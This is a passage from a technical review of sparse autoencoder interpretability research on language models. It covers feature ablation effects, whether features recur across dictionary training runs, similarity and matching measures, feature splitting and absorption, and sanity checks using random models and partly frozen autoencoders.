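For example, suppose a feature adds 1 to the first entry of the state, $x_1$, which directly raises the logit of token A by 1. A later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, where $x_2$ depends on the rest of the prompt, and adds the result to the logit of token B. When $x_2=0$, the neuron is off with or without the feature, so removing the feature changes the two logits by (−1, 0). When $x_2=1$, removing the feature also lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0, so the change is (−1, −1). The cosine similarity of these two changes is 0.71, too low to count as one direction. Attention can have a larger influence, because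 the feature may affect which earlier word the model copies.

Later layers can cause less of this variation when there are fewer of them. The one-layer model that contained the Arabic feature had no later layers to cause it. In Gemma 3 1B, Lee and colleagues found that the estimated effects of late features varied much less with context than those of early features. Consistent directions may therefore be more common near the output than Hoang and colleagues found them to be in the middle of the network.

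### Removing features for a single token

The effect of removing a feature should be easiest to predict when the feature is tied to one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one token and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They selected features whose decoder direction pointed clearly towards one token's input embedding, ablated each one wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text, and averaged the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they ablated random features with similar average activations from the same dictionary.

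The single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers across seven pairings of a model with a family of dictionaries. This is strong evidence that the effect exists, but it can be tiny. The median drop was 0.0024 in Gemma 2 2B with Google's GemmaScope dictionaries, which lowers the token's odds by about 0.2%, and 0.37 in Llama 3.1 8B with the LlamaScope dictionaries, which lowers them by about 31%.

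A feature for "triangle" is active mainly on the word itself, so the test mostly measures whether the model becomes less likely to write "triangle" again immediately afterwards. This doesn't show that the model needs these features for its predictions, although Cho and colleagues call them causally necessary.

Part of the effect also comes from how they chose the features. They repeated the test in nine layers with control features whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the token's embedding. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine. In layer 1 of Llama, the controls lowered the logit by an average of 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the single-token features. Even these controls were much less aligned with the embedding than the single-token features were.

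In Gemma, ablating features in later layers generally changed the output more. The average drop in Gemma 2 9B was 0.006 in layer 8 and 0.616 in layer 39. Llama didn't follow this pattern, since its largest drop was in layer 1.

### Predicting a wrong answer and causing it

A feature may predict a model's behaviour without influencing it. For example, a feature that tracks uncertainty would be more active before wrong answers even if it had no effect on which answer the model chose. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested prediction and influence separately on multiple-choice questions, using the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 and eight datasets.

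They first trained simple classifiers to predict from feature activations whether the model would answer wrongly. Given one wrong and one right answer, the classifiers gave the wrong one the higher risk score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Some of these features might respond to the format, so the researchers varied the prompt template and answer order. They screened out features that depended strongly on either of these, the letter of the correct option, or the text's topic and length. Only 2,205 of 81,304 candidates passed this and the other filters. The researchers then kept 55 of the 300 best predictors, based on how each decoder direction affects the right and wrong answer letters.

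They then intervened on one feature at a time, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the change in the margin, which is the logit of the right answer's letter minus the highest logit among the wrong answers' letters. When they intervened on the question or the options, the selected features changed the margin by 0.187 on average, ignoring sign, compared with 0.146 for random active features. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features had less effect than random ones (0.154 against 0.237).

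Few answers changed. In 41,280 trials on the question and options, the selected features turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. Each combination of a feature and a prompt counts as five trials, one per setting. The selected features corrected 0.19% of the answers that were initially wrong, compared with 0.06% for random features, but the direction of their effect was not stable across templates and answer orders.

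The models' confidence probably explains much of this. In more than nine in ten errors, the model assigned a probability of at least 70% to a wrong answer. Correcting such an error requires changing the margin by at least $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, which is more than four times the average change. A feature could therefore contribute to an error even if removing it changes the margin too little to correct the answer.

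An adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting hallucinations, selected stronger features, which changed the margin by an average of 1.76 at the last token. In 3,650 trials, these features corrected five answers and made nine correct answers wrong. They were active far more often than the other features, and nearly all of them failed the screen for dependence on format and topic.

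### When something else makes up for the loss

A feature can matter even if ablating it has little effect, because other parts of the model may compensate. Suppose a later component uses the larger of two features' activations, and both are 2. Removing either feature leaves the result at 2, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Later layers can also compensate for a removal, as McGrath and colleagues saw when they removed whole layers.

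Hoang and colleagues addressed the first possibility by removing all the pointer-like features for a task at once. They compared the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy after removing random sets of features of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features are active. Accuracy started at 100% because they used only questions the model had answered correctly.

| Task and autoencoder | Features removed | Accuracy, selected features | Accuracy, random features |
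|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Made-up labels, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Fictional rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

Removing the selected set hurt task performance more than removing a random set did on average, in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. Features with diffuse effects can therefore matter a great deal as a group, though Hoang and colleagues don't claim that each one is necessary. A small drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the five copying features may matter little or the set may have left out features that can substitute for them.

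Cho and colleagues look for substitutes for the removed feature by applying the logit lens to the ablated layer. They count a token as recovered if its rank after the ablation is at most twice its original rank, or if it started in the top five and stays in the top ten. Tokens recovered for 96% to 98% of features in LlamaScope dictionaries, compared with 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma 2 models. They conclude that other LlamaScope features compensate for the removed one.

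That conclusion is doubtful. No later layer has run at that point, so nothing has responded to the ablation. High recovery means only that the removed vector had little influence on the token's rank. The random control features "recovered" at least 99.96% of the time, presumably because they had little to do with the token. Llama also has untied embeddings, so a decoder direction that matches a token's input embedding may hardly affect its logit-lens score. Recovery was nearly complete in Llama even though its final logits fell the most.

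Comparing dictionaries for the same layer gives better evidence that several features contribute to the same token's logit. In TopK dictionaries for layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, removing one feature lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.152 when 25 features could be active at once, but by only 0.036 when 100 could. We would expect this if each feature contributed less when more were active. JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend.

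Amplifying a feature is another check, because a substitute can hide the effect of removing a feature but not of strengthening it. In the example with two activations of 2, raising one to 6 raises the result to 6. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues raised their selected features by four standard deviations on the question or options, the margin changed by only 0.268 on average. Substitutes alone therefore don't explain why these features have so little influence, although later layers may counteract amplification as well as removal. Comparing the direct and total effects of the same intervention would show how much of the change later layers cancel.

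## Whether the same features appear in other dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues found a close counterpart in a second model for each of their four hand-picked features, including the one for Arabic script, with activation correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. They also searched for the best match for every other feature in the dictionary. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they ran the same search on the two models' neurons. Features are therefore more reproducible than neurons, but the typical feature has a weaker match than the four examples.

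A feature that appears in only one autoencoder training run may reflect that run rather than the language model. Bricken and colleagues changed the random seeds of both the language model and the autoencoder, so a difference in features could come from either. Most later studies keep the language model fixed and retrain only the autoencoder, so any difference comes from the autoencoder's training.

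### Four measures of similarity

Activation correlation treats a feature as the list of its activations on a fixed sample of text. It only requires running both dictionaries on the same tokens, so it can compare features from different language models.

Cosine similarity compares two features' encoder or decoder directions and doesn't require running the model on text. It is meaningful only if both dictionaries decompose the same layer of the same model. The 37th entry of one model's internal state has no relation to the 37th entry of another's, so features with identical roles in two different models could have a cosine near 0.

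The correlation between two features' logit weights measures how similarly they promote tokens across the vocabulary. Interference weights can dominate this correlation, as they did for the Arabic feature.

Attribution similarity avoids this problem by comparing attributions, which are a feature's activations multiplied by its logit weights for the tokens that actually come next. Suppose two features both have activations of 2, 0 and 1 at three positions, and their logit weights for the tokens that follow are (3, 1, 2) and (3, −4, 2). Both have attributions of (6, 0, 2), because the weights differ only where neither feature is active. The measure therefore works for pairs like the two PLOS One features, whose logit weights correlate negatively.

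Bricken and colleagues rely on activation correlation alone because it agreed with the comparison of logit weights in their one-layer models. This is less safe in a deep model, where logit weights leave out a feature's effects through later layers.

### How the matching rule changes the answer

A similarity measure compares two features, but comparing two dictionaries also requires a rule for pairing their features. Suppose dictionaries A and B have two features each, with the following similarities.

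| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average similarity of 0.875. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which averages 0.725, because pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 averages only 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.7, both features have a counterpart under nearest-neighbour matching, but only A2 has one under one-to-one matching, even though A1 and B1 are the most similar pair in the table.

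*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores: the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in another dictionary, the share of features for which that similarity is above 0.7, and the share that pass a stricter one-to-one test on both encoder and decoder directions.

In real dictionaries, the choice between the two rules matters less than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that one-to-one matching paired most features with their nearest neighbour, and that the share of features with a counterpart was nearly the same under both rules. A cosine cutoff of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is strict, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16.

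### Two training runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of one feedforward block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then matched features between the two autoencoders by encoder direction, and again by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

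By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries for a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each other run, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight. So some features recur reliably, while others hardly ever do.

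The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for those that let more features be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of activations overlapped more than TopK ones. These differences help explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, reported that GPT-2 dictionaries shared over 90% of their features.

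The features without a counterpart were often interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain every feature in two of the dictionaries, and computed detection scores on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One feature, explained as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words. The researchers chose such examples for their contrast, so they don't indicate how common these features are, but they show that a second run may not find a feature with a good explanation score, and that a single run misses features people could interpret.

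When comparing public dictionaries, it also helps to know whether they were trained from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection was, so features that match between two of those dictionaries may match partly because of the shared seed.

### Whether better training makes dictionaries agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that dictionaries can agree far more than these figures suggest. They measure agreement by the average cosine between decoder directions under the best one-to-one matching $m$:

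$$\frac1n\,\max_m\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\mathbf d_i,\mathbf d'_{m(i)})\big| .$$

TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, reached 0.80. That doesn't mean 80% of the features recurred. If 70% of features had a perfect match and the rest had a cosine of 0.33, the average would also be 0.80. (The absolute value also counts exactly opposite directions as a perfect match, although one would raise the logits that the other lowers.)

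Still, about 83% of the matched pairs in one of Song and colleagues' comparisons had a cosine above 0.58, so their dictionaries probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's. Their dictionaries were half the size and decomposed the residual stream rather than a feedforward block's output, and the measure ignores the encoder. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of autoencoder, so their result is closer to the best that tuning can achieve than to what typical dictionaries would show.

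More common features had closer counterparts. Features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for those active more than about 27,000 times. Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar explanations. A language model rated the similarity of the explanations at 1.7 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine below about 0.11, and at 8.3 for those above 0.58.

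The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and its batch version were, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU was. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, support Paulo and Belrose with a much larger experiment. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The table includes some of the other types they tried on the same layer, all with 16,384 features.

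| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most stable but reconstruct activations less well. JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise because it explains nearly as much variance as TopK with 64 active features and has about a third as many unstable features.

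One possible reason for the disagreement is that Song and colleagues average over the whole dictionary. Their ReLU dictionary had many rarely active features, which matched poorly and lowered the average. A ReLU dictionary with fewer such features could rank higher.

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for TopK. If every state is a combination of exactly $k$ features, the autoencoder reconstructs every state perfectly, and the data are varied enough, then two dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. (They also need a condition that no two different sets of activations produce the same state.) Real dictionaries do not reconstruct perfectly, and nobody knows the right number of features. Their synthetic data show why the number matters:

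| True features | Dictionary size | Agreement with the true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the dictionary is larger than it needs to be. Several directions can adequately represent the same true feature, and different runs can learn different ones. In the second row, the dictionary is too small to represent every true feature, so the runs recover the features poorly and agree less with each other.

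Training on more data increases agreement between dictionaries, but only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a strict match in the reference was 2% after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at these smaller budgets, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features would stay the same with more training data. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

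### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more.

A language model's explanations mentioned substrings 39% of the time for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. They mentioned phrases 4% of the time for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Most features that vary between runs are therefore rare ones for word fragments, punctuation and the like.

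Unstable features aren't simply noise, however, because two dictionaries can span the same space with different directions. For example, one dictionary might have decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no features match at a cutoff of 0.7.

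Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable features in GPT-2 share a subspace across runs. A subspace fitted to one run's unstable features described another run's nearly as well. They also made synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane recurred in nearly every run, while those inside it recurred about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared subspaces can cause instability, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show every unstable feature in a real model has this cause. The effective dimension of GPT-2's unstable features is also about 60% of that of the whole space, so knowing that two runs share this subspace doesn't narrow down any one feature much.

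### Unstable features at the top of the ranking

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report a seemingly opposite result. They ranked features by how much ablating each one raised the model's loss. In five models, including GPT-2, only 5–11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the internal state at a few token positions. In the middle layers, these make a single direction account for 70–99.9% of the variance. A TopK autoencoder can represent that direction in many ways. For example, it can produce (1, 0) using one feature with decoder direction (1, 0) and an activation of 1. It can also use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 0.83, because their second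 entries cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't favour either solution within that limit, and different runs learn different ones. A penalty on the sum of activations favours the single feature, because the sum is 1 rather than 1.67.

The example also shows why these features seem important. Ablating the first of the pair leaves (0.5, −0.67), which has a large error in an entry that should be zero. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88–100% of the ablation damage. Much of the measured importance therefore comes from disturbing a cancellation that the autoencoder created, so ablation damage does not prove that the language model uses a feature.

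The finding is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' results because random sets contain few of the features that rebuild the dominant direction, which make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19.

Delisle and Tan corrected the ranking by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. Across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the highest-ranked features but not that of the rest of the dictionary.

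### Matched directions with different effects

All of these overlap figures come from comparing directions. Two features with similar directions could still be active on different tokens or at different strengths, and removing them would then have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing matched features has similar effects in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its one-to-one match from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passes if the squared distance between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

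Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so matching by direction does better than chance. But even among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, which is about as strict as Paulo and Belrose's rule, between 11% and 41% failed.

The arithmetic at the ablated layer shows why a cutoff of 0.7 is lenient here. Let $c$ be the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two lists of activations, and $r$ the ratio of those lists' lengths. The squared difference between what the two features add, relative to the first, is

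$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

With identical activations ($\rho=r=1$) and $c=0.7$, the difference is 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. To pass, $c$ would have to be at least 0.875. If $c$ and $\rho$ are instead both 0.9, the difference is 0.38, so a pair of features can fail even when both values are fairly high.

With the same limit applied, this formula correctly predicted the result at the model's output for about 99% of pairs, so later layers rarely changed the result, at least in these vision models. In a language model, it would take little extra work to include the same calculation with any claim that two dictionaries share a feature.

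### Dictionaries of different sizes

Features in dictionaries of different sizes cannot all correspond one to one. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features for the same model. The smallest had one base64 feature, A/0/45, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. The middle one had the three base64 features already described, which divided those strings between them. The largest had many more base64 features. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

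Nearest-neighbour matching could assign all three base64 features to A/0/45, while one-to-one matching would leave at least two of them without a counterpart in the smallest dictionary. That dictionary has only 512 features, so at most 12.5% of the 4,096 features could have one-to-one partners in it, however well the dictionaries agreed.

Bricken and colleagues traced how features split by comparing the activations of two features only on tokens where one of them was active, and linking pairs with a cosine similarity above about 0.4. Features from a small dictionary could both split and merge in a larger one, so the links did not form a simple tree. The split features also promoted different words. The small dictionary's feature for "the" in mathematical writing promoted general words such as "denominator", while a more specific one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

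One interpretation is that the model has clusters of very similar features, and a smaller dictionary summarises each cluster. If so, a feature may be missing from a smaller dictionary only because that dictionary describes the same behaviour more coarsely.

Absorption makes a general feature harder to accept as a summary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes cases where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a dictionary may have a feature for words starting with L that does not activate on "lion", because a separate feature for "lion" covers that word.

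An autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by building a general concept into a more specific feature. Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0) and "lion" has (0, 1), so the state at the word "lion" is (1, 1). Keeping the concepts separate takes two active features with a total activation of 2. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) produces the same state with an activation of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the "lion" feature includes "starts with L" and the general feature is off at that word.

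Comparing decoder directions can miss the change. The general feature still has the direction (1, 0), so it would match perfectly with a feature that *is* active on "lion". The "lion" feature has a cosine of 0.71 with a pure "lion" direction, which just passes the usual cutoff. Comparing activations would reveal the difference if the text contained enough of the absorbed words. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of differences between seeds, partly because absorption gets worse with longer training, while the overlap between seeds improves.

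Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed two further ways to compare dictionaries. In one, called stitching, they insert features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the new feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the new feature probably repeats what existing features already cover, and can replace them.

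A meta-autoencoder is a second sparse autoencoder trained on the first one's decoder directions. It expresses each feature as a combination of a few more general ones. One meta-autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into directions related to scientists, Germany and famous people. A large dictionary may therefore contain features that a smaller one represents as combinations of more general features, and neither size gives a final list of basic units.

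### Dictionaries built from known labels

Two learned dictionaries can agree and still both leave something out. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore compared learned dictionaries with one whose features they computed from labels on the prompts. The prompts were sentences that GPT-2 Small can complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They labelled each prompt with the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the two first appear.

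Their first test concerns whether a dictionary's reconstructions contain what the model needs for the task. For sufficiency, they replace the internal state $\mathbf{x}$ with the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and measure how well the model still does. For necessity, they delete the reconstruction and keep only the error, added to the average state $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\mathbf{x}\;\rightarrow\;\bar{\mathbf{x}}+(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}).$$

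If the dictionary captured everything relevant, performance should fall as far as it does when the average state alone replaces $\mathbf{x}$.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" is normally 3.0 above that of "John", and using the average state reduces this margin to 0.5. If the reconstruction gives a margin of 2.7, it preserves 90% of the original and looks sufficient. But if the error alone still gives 2.0, deleting the reconstruction has reduced the margin by only 1.0 out of a possible 2.5. The part that the dictionary missed is enough to produce most of the margin.

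Both tests assess the dictionary as a whole, so Makelov and colleagues also tested whether changing a few features could edit one attribute, such as the name that should come next. They chose the features separately for each prompt and ignored the features' explanations, so a dictionary could do well without using the researchers' categories. The autoencoders found interpretable features for the task but gave less control than the labelled dictionary. Autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes per edit than those trained on general web text.

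They also found two problems that matching features between runs might not reveal. In occlusion, the autoencoder learns only the larger of two relevant attributes, even when the difference in size is slight. Every run could miss the same attribute, so the dictionaries would match even though they all lacked it. In over-splitting, the autoencoder splits a simple two-way distinction into many features with no clear interpretation. Researchers can use labels to detect both problems, but only on tasks where they already know which attributes matter.

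### When a counterpart is missing

A feature with no apparent counterpart in another dictionary may be an artefact of one training run, or it may represent a concept that the other dictionary divides differently or lacks. A counterpart may also exist but fall just short of the similarity cutoff. Comparing activations as well as directions should catch most counterparts missed this way.

Delisle and Tan's top-ranked features are artefacts in this sense. They had high importance scores, but a small change to the training objective made most of the top 50 recur. Retraining with new seeds and a slightly different sparsity penalty is therefore a useful check on any feature that seems important. A feature's absence from a single other run is weak evidence that it is an artefact, since even features that recur in most runs will sometimes be missing.

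If the other dictionary splits the concept differently, several of its features together should reproduce the original feature's effect. Li tested this with combinations of up to eight features and with a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary. Of the 2,048, 1,222 and 544 poorly matched pairs in his three settings, the weighted sum reproduced the ablation for at most 11. Splitting explained very few of the missing counterparts in those vision models. This is compatible with the shared subspaces in GPT-2, because two dictionaries can span the same space while their features are active on different tokens, in which case no fixed combination will match. Without the same experiment on a language model, it is unclear how many counterparts are missing in language models because of splitting.

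Stitching tests whether the other dictionary is incomplete by adding the unmatched feature to it and checking whether its reconstruction improves. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to recur and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. But choosing features by how often they recur favours common ones, and could discard an interpretable feature like the one for Supreme Court citations, which was missing from the second run.

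## The same tests applied to random models and random dictionaries

A high score on a test is evidence of learning only if features score lower where no learning took place. Suppose 90% of the features from a trained model pass a test, and 80% of those from a model with random weights also pass. Passing is then weak evidence of learning, because a feature from the trained model is only 1.125 times as likely to pass as one from the random model. If 10% of the random model's features passed, a feature from the trained model would be nine times as likely to pass.

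Researchers have measured the second percentage in two ways. Some randomise the language model and train an ordinary autoencoder on it. Others keep the trained language model and fix part of the autoencoder at random values.

### Shuffled weights in the one-layer model

As a control, Bricken and colleagues in 2023 shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the dictionary's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

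This was their own informal reading, and they published the features so that others could check it. Automated explanation scores also distinguished the random version of that small model from the trained one.

### Random weights in larger models

The separation did not hold up at larger scale. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported this in 2025 in a paper first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later renamed *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

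- the model as it was before training began
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance, matrix by matrix
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept
- a noise control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurred

They scored 100 features from each dictionary by fuzzing and measured the area under the ROC curve. Here, that is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

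In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which is consistent with the 2023 result. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

Some failures do lower explanation scores. When Heap and colleagues trained a dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model on only a million tokens, its scores dropped sharply in the later layers.

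### Why random weights leave readable features

In the first three altered versions, a token such as "small" enters the network as the same vector every time. That vector stays in the residual stream at every layer, even if the blocks do nothing useful.

A random transformation also preserves the kind of structure that autoencoders look for. If a state is a sparse sum of directions, $\mathbf{x}=\sum_j a_j\mathbf{f}_j$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

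$$W\mathbf{x}=\sum_j a_j\,(W\mathbf{f}_j).$$

The directions have changed, but the coefficients $a_j$ are the same and just as sparse. This sparsity comes from the text, where most words are rare. An autoencoder can therefore learn the new directions instead of the old ones.

The equation doesn't cover nonlinear layers, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. The outputs were often easier to describe sparsely than the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in random transformers.

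The noise control fits this account. Its tokens have no consistent vectors, so no feature can detect a particular token, and the explanation scores fall to chance. Chess may be another case where the input supplies less of the structure. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They note that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, whereas in language a rare word like "serendipitous" already has a meaning of its own.

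### Single tokens and abstract features

A commenter in the online discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* replied to the paper that random models score well because single-token features are the easiest to explain. A language model can readily predict activations from a hypothesis as simple as "activates on this token".

The published examples support this. Heap and colleagues show the strongest examples for three randomly chosen features from each version of the largest model. All nine features from the random versions are active on one token in those examples. One responds to "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", which have only the token in common. Another responds to "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". By contrast, one feature from the trained model responds to "Development" and "Authority"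 in phrases about economic development. (The trained model also has a feature that responds only to "Security" in its examples, so single-token features aren't limited to random models.)

To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues took each feature's strongest examples and calculated the entropy of how its total activation was distributed across tokens. A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while a feature whose activation is split equally among "ice", "cold", "frozen" and "winter" has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way.

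Entropy alone is a poor measure of abstraction, since the noise control had high entropy throughout and its features meant nothing. It's more useful alongside the explanation score. In random models, features active on more varied tokens had worse explanations, but the trained model had some features with both high entropy and high scores. So the reply is right that average scores hide differences in abstraction. A better test would compare explanation scores only among features active on similarly varied tokens.

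Heap and colleagues also defend autoencoders by pointing out that a random network still carries information about its input, and that a feature for "small" may describe that information correctly. The explanation is then true, but it describes information the model received rather than something it learned to compute.

### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They first tested whether autoencoders can recover known features from artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial state from about 20 of them. Every dictionary had the correct size and sparsity, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. A true direction counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8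 with it.

In one version, every true feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the features. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67% of the variance.

In a more realistic version, each feature appeared in anywhere from about three in a million states to 6% of them. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%. The recovered features were nearly always the most common ones, so these percentages overstate the failure for a typical state. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Still, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the right features.

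### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

The researchers then trained ordinary dictionaries and three restricted kinds on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Each restricted kind limits what training can change:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
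- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The frozen decoder's directions contain some information about the model's activations. In the main comparisons, the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they point more often in directions along which the activations vary a lot.

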